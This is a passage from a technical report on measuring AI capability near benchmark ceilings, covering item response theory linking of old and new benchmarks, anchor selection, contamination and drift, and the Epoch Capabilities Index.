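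Repetition separated models clearly in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by nine points on single attempts (66.5% to 57.4%) and by 30 points on the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts (47.5% to 17.6%). The benchmark is far from saturated, however. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) comes closer to a ceiling. It compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at finding the causes of system failures. Sol's lead was only 2 to 7 points on the share of cases solved in at least one of three attempts, but Sol solved just 7–8% of cases in some attempts and not others, compared with 32–36% for Luna.

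The number of attempts needed to distinguish two capability levels grows quickly near the ceiling. On the running example's 100 questions, distinguishing capability 5 from 6 takes about nine attempts at each question, and distinguishing 7 from 8 takes about 490.

Those figures assume that every question is equally hard and that each attempt is an independent draw. In practice, many tasks give the same result every time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent based on GPT-5 on tasks close to the limit of its ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always solved about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts add new information mainly on the mixed tasks.

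### Higher reliability thresholds

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Raising the threshold to 80% or 99% seems to offer a way to keep measuring strong models on tasks that they already do well. But METR fits only two numbers per model, the 50% horizon h and a slope β, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that turns them into the horizon for any success rate p:

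horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of ten hours and β = 1, the formula gives horizons of two and a half hours at 80% and about six minutes at 99%. Both values come from the same curve, so they add no evidence beyond the 50% horizon. Better results on very long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon, because they change the slope of the whole curve.

Measuring a 99% horizon would take far more data. One of the main contributors to METR's time horizon work estimated in January 2026 that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. About the same number of consecutive successes is needed to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. Faulty tasks also limit the measurement, because if they capped success rates at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

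Correcting or removing faulty questions can let a saturated benchmark separate models again. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from 15 older benchmarks and checked by hand every question that at least one leading model had missed. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' errors. Genuine mistakes remained after the researchers corrected or removed those questions, and on most benchmarks no model they tested in early 2025 got a perfect score. The size of a cleaned benchmark still limits how well it can separate models. The cleaned GSM8K sample has 274 questions, so a perfect score on it rules out only error rates above about 1.1%.

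## Linking an old benchmark to a harder one

Cleaning a benchmark or repeating its questions keeps it useful a little longer, but a harder benchmark is eventually needed to distinguish between models that have mastered it. The two benchmarks have different scales, so a score of 30% on the new one may require more capability than 95% on the old one. Older models, which the risk regression also needs, may have no scores on the new benchmark.

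Exam boards have the same problem when pupils in different years sit different papers. Their solution is linking, which converts results from two tests to one scale. Capability scales have no natural zero or unit, so if two tests measure the same capability, their scales can differ only in where zero lies and how large a unit is. Two numbers, A and B, then convert one to the other:

old = A × new + B

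An analyst can find A and B only if some questions or some test-takers appear in both tests. These are the anchors.

### Common questions, common models and joint fits

If the new test repeats some of the old questions, the analyst can fit each test separately and compare the two sets of estimates for the shared questions. A textbook chapter, *IRT Equating using mirt*, explains that when questions fit an IRT model, their difficulties and slopes should agree across the two fits, apart from a linear conversion and estimation error, regardless of the test-takers' ability. Revised benchmarks suit this design. For example, the problems that Epoch AI left unchanged in the corrected version of FrontierMath could serve as the shared questions. But a harder benchmark often has entirely new questions.

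When two benchmarks share no questions, the models have to be the anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models this way to join separately fitted parts of a large question bank, adjusting each part's scale until the same models show matching performance across the parts. This is easier with models than with people, because testers can rarely get every examinee to answer every question and so rely on smaller, less reliable sets of anchors. A model can take both tests in full, and if its weights are fixed, it learns nothing from the first that could help on the second.

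The analyst can also fit both tests jointly, which gives each model that took both a single capability estimate. Lee and Ban (2007) compared this procedure with two others used for exams. One fits the tests separately and links the results with a conversion, and the other holds the questions' parameters fixed and transforms the scores. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses an approach inspired by IRT to estimate one capability level for each model across several benchmarks. Epoch AI's index also comes from a joint fit.

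A joint fit uses all the data and can include models that took only one of the tests. But it produces a single estimate for each anchor even when the results from the two tests are inconsistent. With separate fits, the analyst can plot the anchors' old values against their new ones and see whether they lie on a line. It makes sense to start with separate fits and switch to a joint fit only if they do.

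### The mean/sigma conversion

Marco's mean/sigma method of 1977 chooses A and B so that the anchors have the same average and the same spread on both scales:

A = (standard deviation of the anchors on the old scale)/(standard deviation on the new scale)

B = (mean on the old scale) − A × (mean on the new scale)

Suppose three models took both tests. Their capabilities are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on the old scale and −1, 0 and 1 on the new one. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, so A is 0.5. The means are 1.5 and 0, so B is 1.5:

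old = 0.5 × new + 1.5

If a newer model took only the harder test and has a capability of 2.4 on that test's scale, its capability on the old scale is 0.5 × 2.4 + 1.5 = 2.7.

Converting a model's score from the old benchmark to the new one and back should return the original score. The mean/sigma conversion does this, but ordinary regression does not when the anchors scatter, because regressing old on new gives a different line from regressing new on old.

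### Matching whole curves

With common questions, the analyst applies the same formulas to the questions' difficulties, but some difficulties are almost impossible to estimate. Suppose four shared questions have difficulties of −4, −1, 0 and 1 on the new test's scale, and the old test's fit gives the same values except that the easiest question is at −6. If that question has a slope of 1, its two difficulty estimates predict success rates within two percentage points of each other for every model of capability 0 or more, because these models nearly always answer it correctly. Yet the standard deviation of the difficulties is 2.2 in the new test's fit and 3.1 in the old test's, so mean/sigma gives an A of 1.44 instead of 1.

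Haebara's method (1980) and Stocking and Lord's (1983) avoid this by comparing predicted success rates instead of difficulties. Both choose A and B so that the shared questions' curves, once converted from the new scale to the old one, fit the old curves as closely as possible. Haebara's method minimises the squared gap between each question's two curves, summed over the shared questions and a range of capabilities. Stocking and Lord's method first adds up the old curves and the converted curves separately, which gives two expected numbers of correct answers at each capability, and then minimises the squared gap between these totals. If one question's converted curve is five points too high and another's is five points too low at the same capability, the errors cancel in Stocking and Lord's method, but both count in Haebara's.

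Testers usually prefer Stocking and Lord's method or Haebara's to mean/sigma when slopes vary between questions and some estimates are noisy, as is normal for AI benchmarks. Stocking and Lord's method suits cases where only the total score matters, while Haebara's matches individual questions more strictly. Both work by matching the curves of shared questions. If the tests have only models in common, the analyst has to use mean/sigma on the models' capabilities or fit the tests jointly.

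### A saturated anchor

The choice of anchors matters more than the choice of method. In the example with three models, suppose a ceiling on the old benchmark lowers the strongest anchor's reading from 2.0 to 1.7.

| Anchor | New scale | Old scale, true | Old scale, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Strongest | 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
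| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The conversion is now old = 0.36 × new + 1.4, which puts the newer model's capability at about 2.27 instead of 2.7. The ceiling lowered only one anchor, by 0.3, but the newer model's error is 0.43 because that model is stronger than all the anchors and the slope error grows with distance from them. Even stronger models will have larger errors. Converting in the other direction doesn't avoid the problem, since an old model at 0.5 should convert to −2 on the new scale but comes out at −2.5.

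The problem is hard to detect from the anchors, because the faulty line misses their readings by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.06, which looks like ordinary noise. Leaving out the strongest anchor restores the correct conversion but makes it less precise. If the anchors' old-scale values have a standard error of 0.1, the converted value for the newer model has a standard error of 0.18 with three sound anchors and 0.42 with only the two weaker ones. The 0.42 is about as large as the error from keeping the saturated anchor.

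A floor on the new test causes the opposite error. If the weakest anchor's true value is −1 but the new benchmark can't measure below −0.6, the anchors' spread on the new scale shrinks, A rises to 0.62, and the newer model's score converts to 2.9. An analyst who picks anchors at random from a leaderboard could easily have both problems at once.

Anchors therefore have to lie in the range where both tests are informative, and that range may be very narrow. The table below shows the standard error of each model's capability for the eight models in the running example. It covers the old benchmark, which has 100 questions with difficulty 2.5 and slope 2, and two possible replacements of 100 questions each. One replacement is hard and steep, and the other is a little easier and flatter.

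| True capability | Old benchmark (difficulty 2.5, slope 2) | Hard and steep (difficulty 5.5, slope 2) | Flatter (difficulty 4.5, slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

With the steep replacement, only the model of capability 4 has a standard error below 0.4 on both tests. One anchor can determine B if the analyst already knows A, but it can't determine A. The flatter benchmark measures the models of capability 5 to 7 less precisely, but the models of capability 2, 3 and 4 can all serve as anchors between it and the old benchmark.

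### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

Even with well-placed anchors, the conversion holds for a new model only if both tests measure the same single capability. If they don't, the constants A and B describe an average relation among the anchors, and a model with an unusual mix of skills will get the wrong converted score.

The size of such errors can be estimated from the correlation between models' capabilities on the two benchmarks. If the correlation is r, the typical gap between a converted capability and one measured directly is √(2(1 − r)), in standard deviations of capability. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions, which gives a typical gap of 0.14 standard deviations. It reports a correlation of 0.80 between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics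 competition, which gives a typical gap of 0.63.

Neither figure transfers directly to frontier models. The ARC result comes from thousands of checkpoints of small models, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and such a wide range of ability raises any correlation. The AIME result comes from only 12 models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, and part of the gap is measurement noise. The AIME result is still a warning, because two editions of the same competition should be about as easy to link as any pair of tests. Most of the ten benchmarks in the small-model study correlated strongly with one another, with the exception of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

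Truong and his co-authors also tested something close to linking. They estimated each model's capability from only the easier questions of a benchmark, then predicted its results on the harder ones. The predictions were close, both within benchmarks and from ARC Easy to ARC Challenge. This only worked because other models had already answered the hard questions, which let the researchers estimate how difficult those questions were.

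Even within a single benchmark, assuming one underlying ability can be a close approximation but measurably wrong. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted IRT models to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. Ability on science, technology and mathematics subjects had a correlation of 0.965 with ability on the rest, but a two-ability fit predicted held-out answers better than a one-ability fit. Since 78% of the questions are outside those subjects, a link from MMLU to a harder mathematics test would favour models with strong mathematics training.

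The practical effect of this is less clear. Paquin and Jain report that choosing the top 50 models by total score leaves out about 22% of the models that a science ranking would pick. But they also found that the loss was just as large when they used random groups of 19 subjects instead, so it comes from ranking on any subset of subjects.

Total scores can also conceal large differences between anchors. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models based on Llama 3 differed by only seven correct answers, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Some differences had more to do with answer format than with skill. Another pair of models had totals 14 apart, and removing the estimated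 effect of which answer was correct ("Yes" or "No", say) moved their ranks by hundreds of places in opposite directions. Because so many models score close together, hundreds of places may be a small difference in capability, but an analyst with only three anchors can't average out such effects.

Luo and colleagues found that the answer-format pattern was stronger when evaluators scored the option's label (A, B, C or D) than when they scored its text. Takayama and Shimizu ran into a related problem when they jointly fitted MMLU results from two leaderboards that had some models in common. The two evaluation protocols gave systematically different ability estimates. If evaluators change the prompt, the scoring or the tools along with the benchmark, the effects of these changes will appear in the link as differences in difficulty.

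Safety benchmarks are much further from measuring a single dimension. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to eight of them, using up to 192 models. One common factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities and fitted badly, while three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context) explained 77%. Ability on HarmBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests, correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A linear conversion between those two would be meaningless. Analysts replacing a saturated safety benchmark should look for a harder test of the same factor.

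### Drift in difficulty

A shared question is a good anchor only if it is as hard for new models as it was for old ones of equal capability. Two common reasons this fails are that the question appeared in a model's training data and that developers trained the model heavily on questions of that type.

Contamination is the better studied of the two. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat a leaked question as an anchor that no longer works. They compared models' accuracy on the original questions of four benchmarks with their accuracy on paraphrases, since a model that has the skill should do equally well on both. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Training on the test set raised accuracy on the originals by 19 points relative to the paraphrases,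 after adjusting for clean models, while training only on the legitimate training questions had no such effect.

Scoring 47 public models on the paraphrases instead of the originals left their ranking almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.997). Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed clear signs that the model had gained more from contamination than its peers. The largest gain was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

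A and B depend on the capability values themselves, so a link needs more than a stable ranking. If leaks raise every model's old-scale capability by the same amount, B offsets the shift and the conversions remain consistent. But newer models are more likely to have seen an old benchmark. If only the newest anchor's old-scale capability in the three-model example is 0.2 too high, the capability of 2.4 converts to 3.0 instead of 2.7. Xiao and Cheng's method can't detect contamination that all models share, and they warn that it may miss leaks in models trained with reinforcement learning. Their public models also predate today's reasoning models.

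Paraphrasing a question can't reveal whether models were trained on that type of question, since the paraphrase is of the same type. The evidence that such training changes question difficulty is less direct. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of every MMLU question twice, from 99 early models such as Pythia and Llama 2 and from 606 more recent ones. The two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.832, while estimation noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.967. By a rough calculation, the typical question's difficulty shifted by about half a standard deviation. If the shifts are independent, they nearly cancel over several hundred shared questions but leave a noticeable error in the link with only 20. They don't cancel if newer models find a whole subject easier.

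About 30% of MMLU questions were noticeably easier or harder for Yi models than for Llama models of similar ability. For Solar models, the figure was 45%. Both shares were higher among science questions. If the anchor set contained only one developer's models, the conversion between benchmarks would reflect that developer's peculiarities.

An analyst can find the questions whose difficulty shifted by adapting a test that Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*. They fitted the same benchmark separately in up to 11 languages and took the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors. They used the anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than expected. The analyst can follow the same steps, comparing old and new models instead of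 languages, then drop the questions that shifted and repeat the fit. The procedure assumes that at least some questions are stable, and it can't detect a shift that affects every question equally.

Dhar and colleagues also found that translation preserves the difficulty of questions better than their slope. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between languages on the ranking of the mathematics questions was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for slope. This supports using methods that depend mainly on difficulty when data are scarce.

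### Too few test-takers

IRT comes from exams with thousands of pupils and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated the consequences under 18,000 conditions, taking question difficulties and model capabilities from six widely used benchmarks. They compared four estimation tools. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or their capabilities did not follow a bell curve. The anchor set for a saturated benchmark is typically small and its models' capabilities are clustered, so the faster tools could be unreliable there.

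Real data show the same instability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the questions with the steepest slopes in one half were also steep in the other. Without constraints, the top 25 questions kept only 28% of their slope on one benchmark and 38% on another. Priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. On all eight benchmarks, they rejected the simpler assumption that all questions have the same slope. For an analyst with few models, constrained slopes are a reasonable compromise between that false assumption and unstable estimates.

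Counting models overstates the number of independent test-takers. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 leaderboard entries came from 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of base family and size. Takayama and Shimizu note that querying the same model repeatedly reduces noise in its answers but doesn't add an independent test-taker.

Truong and colleagues propose working around the shortage of test-takers by recording success rates or the probability of the correct answer instead of right or wrong. In their simulation, this recovered question difficulties almost perfectly from two test-takers, whereas right-or-wrong scoring required at least 64. But the simulated models followed the IRT equation exactly, with very little noise in the probabilities. Testing two real models would also not show how a third model family differs from them.

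A shortage of models weakens common-question links more than common-model links. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that adding models improved the estimates of questions, while adding questions improved the estimates of models. Most benchmarks have plenty of questions, so evaluators can usually measure each anchor model well and need only a modest number of anchor models to estimate the linking constants A and B.

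### A minimum overlap plan

The plan depends mostly on the number of anchor models and how widely they are spread. The table gives the standard error of the converted value for the new model at 2.4 in the earlier example, with anchors spaced evenly on the new scale. The middle column assumes that each anchor deviates from the conversion line by about 0.1 on the old scale, roughly what one would expect from measurement noise alone. The last column assumes 0.3, to allow for models that are better at one test than the other.

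| Anchors | Range on the new scale | Error if anchors deviate by 0.1 | Error if anchors deviate by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 6 | −1 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −2 to 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 6 | −2 to 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −2 to 2 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Doubling the range helps more than doubling the number of anchors. Three anchors are too few regardless of the range, because they can't show whether the deviations are 0.1 or 0.3. About ten models from at least four developers is a sensible minimum, though this is a judgement based on the arithmetic, and no study has tested it on AI benchmarks.

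Each anchor model should score between about 5% and 95% of the practical ceiling on both tests. Current frontier models usually score too high on the old test, and the weakest models score too low on the new one. The best anchors are often last year's leading models and this year's smaller ones, and using both also helps to separate capability from release date. If only some of the anchors have a recent change in training, such as long reasoning before answering, comparing them with the rest shows whether the change shifts the conversion. A few anchors should have open weights so that anyone can rerun them later.

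The best time to start testing models on both benchmarks is when the harder one first becomes available and the leading models still make plenty of mistakes on the old one. Evaluators who wait until the old benchmark has saturated must rely on older models, some of which developers may already have withdrawn. Evaluators should keep testing each new release on both benchmarks until new models reach the old one's ceiling, because later anchors extend the range toward the capability levels the forecasts cover.

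All anchors should take both tests under the same conditions, with the same prompts, tools, limits on effort and scoring. Truong and colleagues needed only 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark to estimate a new model's capability, once they had question difficulties estimated from other models' results. A new benchmark has no difficulty estimates at first, so the first group of anchors has to take it in full.

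Before using the conversion, the analyst should also check the anchors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that flags a model whose pattern of answers is improbable for its overall ability, such as one that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. On HarmBench, with a false alarm rate of 10%, the statistic caught at least 80% of the runs in which a prompt had told the model to be as cautious as possible on only some of the questions. A model that is extra cautious on every question looks like a model with a different overall ability, so the analyst has to compare its estimated ability with earlier estimates for the same model.

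Another check is to leave out each anchor in turn, recompute A and B from the rest, and predict the missing anchor's old-scale value. In the example with the ceiling, the two weaker anchors predict 2.0 for the strongest, but its measured value is 1.7. With only two other anchors, chance could explain a miss of that size, but with ten anchors chance would be a less likely explanation. Repeating the link with only the older anchors and then only the newer ones tests for drift.

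When no model scores in the informative range of both tests, evaluators can link each test to a third benchmark of intermediate difficulty. The errors in the two links combine, so if they are independent and each link has a standard error of 0.15, the final conversion has a standard error of about 0.21. A bridging benchmark works better if its questions vary widely in difficulty. Truong and colleagues found no reliable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they attributed to the questions being nearly equal in difficulty.

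## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a linked scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links 41 benchmarks on one scale, using the models they have in common. Epoch AI offers it as a way to compare models over periods long enough for single benchmarks to saturate, which makes it an obvious capability covariate for a risk regression. The index has no maximum value, but saturation can still affect it, contrary to what some commentators assume. A model's place on the index comes from its benchmark scores, and adding benchmarks that every leading model has mastered doesn't help to separate those models.

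### The original fit

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent set-up, and others from outside sources whose prompts and software varied. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because a model links benchmarks only if it has scores on several. They then estimated every capability, difficulty and slope jointly by fitting the S-curve described earlier.

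The Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted by least squares, with a penalty on large parameter values. When a model has a perfect score on a benchmark, the squared error barely changes whether the model's capability is somewhat or far above the benchmark's difficulty. The model's other scores and the penalty therefore determine its estimated capability.

The scale agreed fairly well with outside data. Capability on this scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Among the most capable models, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress, so small errors could change their order.

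### How the current fit treats a model near the ceiling

Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a probability distribution over possible capabilities. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, with a 90% interval around it. The fit uses only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about release dates, developers or training compute.

The fit treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. This distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. A perfect score becomes 99.9%, the kind of substitution discussed earlier.

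Under Epoch AI's published formulas, recording a perfect score as 99.9% can count against the strongest models. If a model is far above a benchmark's difficulty, the fit predicts a score even closer to 100%, so the recorded score is slightly lower than predicted. On ARC-AGI, with a noise level of 0.1 (the centre of the fit's starting assumptions), a perfect score is most likely for a model at about ECI 167 and less than half as likely for a model at ECI 174. For much stronger models, each additional ECI point makes the recorded score 1.23 times less likely.

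One such benchmark has little effect on the estimate, but the effects add up. Suppose a model scores 50% on four benchmarks and 100% on ten much easier ones, all with ARC-AGI's slope and a noise level of 0.1. The four informative scores would estimate the model's capability with a standard error of about 1 ECI point, and the ten perfect scores would pull that estimate down by about 2 points. In practice the fit can offset some of this pull by adjusting the slopes and noise of the easy benchmarks, and evaluators often don't run old tests on new models. An analyst who refits the scale could avoid the problem by using the probability of scoring 99.9% *or more*, which never falls as capability rises.

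The fit also assumes that scores vary less near the ends of the scale:

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

With a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 2 points at 99%. Least squares gave a two-point miss the same weight at every score, but the current fit gives a two-point miss near the ceiling about as much weight as a ten-point miss in the middle. This lets the fit draw more information from small differences between strong models, but it also makes the fit more sensitive to faulty questions, which can lower a strong model's score by a few points for reasons unrelated to capability.

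To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Models that qualify keep all their scores, including those near 0 or 1. The rule excludes models whose scores give almost no information about their capability, but it also excludes a very strong model until it has been tested on enough hard benchmarks. A risk regression that uses the index therefore drops that model at the ceiling, and the analyst may not notice because the model never appears in the data.

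The expected score rises from 10% to 90% over about 21 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and over 55 points on one with WeirdML's. At ECI 174, the expected scores are 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, so neither would usually count towards the four. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the leading models cross ARC-AGI's 21-point range in a year and a half. If all benchmarks were that steep, keeping four in range would take nearly three new ones a year.

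Finally, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the results so that two reference models have fixed scores, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other model expresses uncertainty about its distance from them. A model at 174 is further from GPT-5 than GPT-5 is from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any revision to the reference models' underlying estimates is magnified in its score. If new data raised the underlying estimate for GPT-5 by one point, GPT-5 would stay at 150 and the model at 174 would drop to 171.9, even if its own results hadn't changed.

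### Few benchmarks at the top

A reading as high as 174 could rest on only four benchmarks, the minimum under the inclusion rule. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page compares models on parts of the index and gives some idea of how much room remains for higher scores. The best score by any model is 100% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, its hardest problems, 90% on Mystery Game Puzzles and 79% on Chess Puzzles.

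The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates it, because few models have done well on these tests and most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. An overestimate raises the ECI scores of the models that do well on these benchmarks. If a model's ECI score rests on four equally informative benchmarks and the fit places one of them 4 points too high, the ECI score is about 1 point too high. As later models succeed on that benchmark, the fit can correct its difficulty, which lowers the earlier models' ECI scores.

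Anyone who regresses risk on ECI should record the date they downloaded the scores. If they update the scores a year later, those of older models may have changed, which would change the risk slope without any new information about risk.

The fit also can't account for how much independent evidence a benchmark contains, because it uses only each benchmark's average score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight. This matters most where few benchmarks remain. Splitting one of four equally informative benchmarks raises its share of the evidence from a quarter to two fifths. It also narrows the model's interval by about a tenth, because the fit treats four measurements as five. Using results for individual questions would solve this, but Ho and colleagues chose averages because many benchmarks have no other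 published results.

Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro's ECI at 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The upper side of the interval is nearly twice as long as the lower side, as expected if the scores are stronger evidence against lower capability than against higher capability. If the log-odds of harm rose by 0.1 per ECI point, the odds at the top of the interval would be about twice those at the bottom.

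### One number and one curve

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that the curve ECI assumes determines the size of its units. Other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, and each would space the models differently. A risk slope per unit of capability is meaningful only if a unit is the same size everywhere on the scale.

The choice of curve hardly matters in the middle of a benchmark, but it matters a lot near the ceiling. The table compares the S-curve that Epoch AI uses with one based on the normal distribution. Both have the same steepness at a score of 50%, set to match ARC-AGI's.

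| Score | ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, Epoch AI's curve | Same, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| 99% | 21.9 | 17.7 |
| 99.9% | 32.9 | 23.5 |

Scores between 10% and 90% place a model almost equally well with either curve. When an ECI estimate depends on scores of 99% or more, the choice of curve can change it by several points.

Lewis regards the choice of curve as a minor problem for long-run trends. ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so any reasonable curve would show the same broad rise. Lewis is more concerned about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and steepness. Chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks may not all relate to capability in the same way. Without the assumption of a shared curve, the data determine only the order of the models, not the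 distances between them.

Lewis also suspects that newer benchmarks have changed what the scale measures. Many benchmarks released after 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those from before 2024, or about twice as steep when Lewis removed the penalty on large values. If the newer tests define capability at the top of the scale, reasoning models will rise above the earlier trend partly because the tests suit them. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

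Epoch AI found that the best ECI rose 90% faster from April 2024 onwards. It also compared the index with three other measures and concluded that several of them had clearly accelerated. Lewis identifies WeirdML as an exception and counts this in favour of the objection because WeirdML is a single benchmark with an unusually flat curve. Epoch AI acknowledges that few benchmarks span enough generations of models for such a comparison and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

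Ho and colleagues accept much of the criticism, including that a single number is a simplification, but they defend the number because it predicts well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched their capability scale. The second distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. They call the S-curve an approximation and relax it in an appendix.

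However, the ECI can predict benchmark scores well and still be a poor covariate for risk. Suppose two models have the same ECI, but one is stronger at mathematics and the other at coding. If the outcome is successful cyberattacks, the coding model is probably more dangerous, but a regression on the ECI predicts the same risk for both. Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for software engineering and mathematics, and the software score would be a better covariate here. However, it relies on fewer benchmarks, so saturation would affect it sooner.

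### Detecting an acceleration

An index that spans many generations of models can show whether progress is speeding up, which matters for forecasts based on the release trend. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which capability grew steadily until a chosen date and then accelerated, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose at a constant rate throughout. They fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint to the strongest models' estimated capabilities, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

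With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long, but the size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend it for flagging periods to investigate alongside other evidence, and they suggest that methods from time-series statistics might do better.

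On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2. The simulations also can't rule out Lewis's explanation, because their benchmarks became harder at a steady rate and didn't shift towards the skills of newer models.

### Recent readings and METR's assessment of Anthropic

Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169. Five points is about four months of progress at the pace since 2024. If both scores were as uncertain as Gemini 3 Pro's and their errors were independent, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors. That would be decent evidence that Fable 5.2 is ahead but weak evidence about how far. With a risk slope of 0.1 per point, a five-point gap would raise the estimated odds of harm by 65%.

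METR has already used the growth rate of such an index to assess whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

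Unlike a single reading, the ratio of the two growth rates doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. But it does change if the scale is stretched unevenly. If the fit exaggerated distances by a third in the range that Anthropic's models have covered since October 2025, a measured ratio of 1.9 would really be about 1.4. Saturation could cause the opposite error by compressing the newest models' readings and hiding some of their progress. METR lists increasing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the limits of its evidence.

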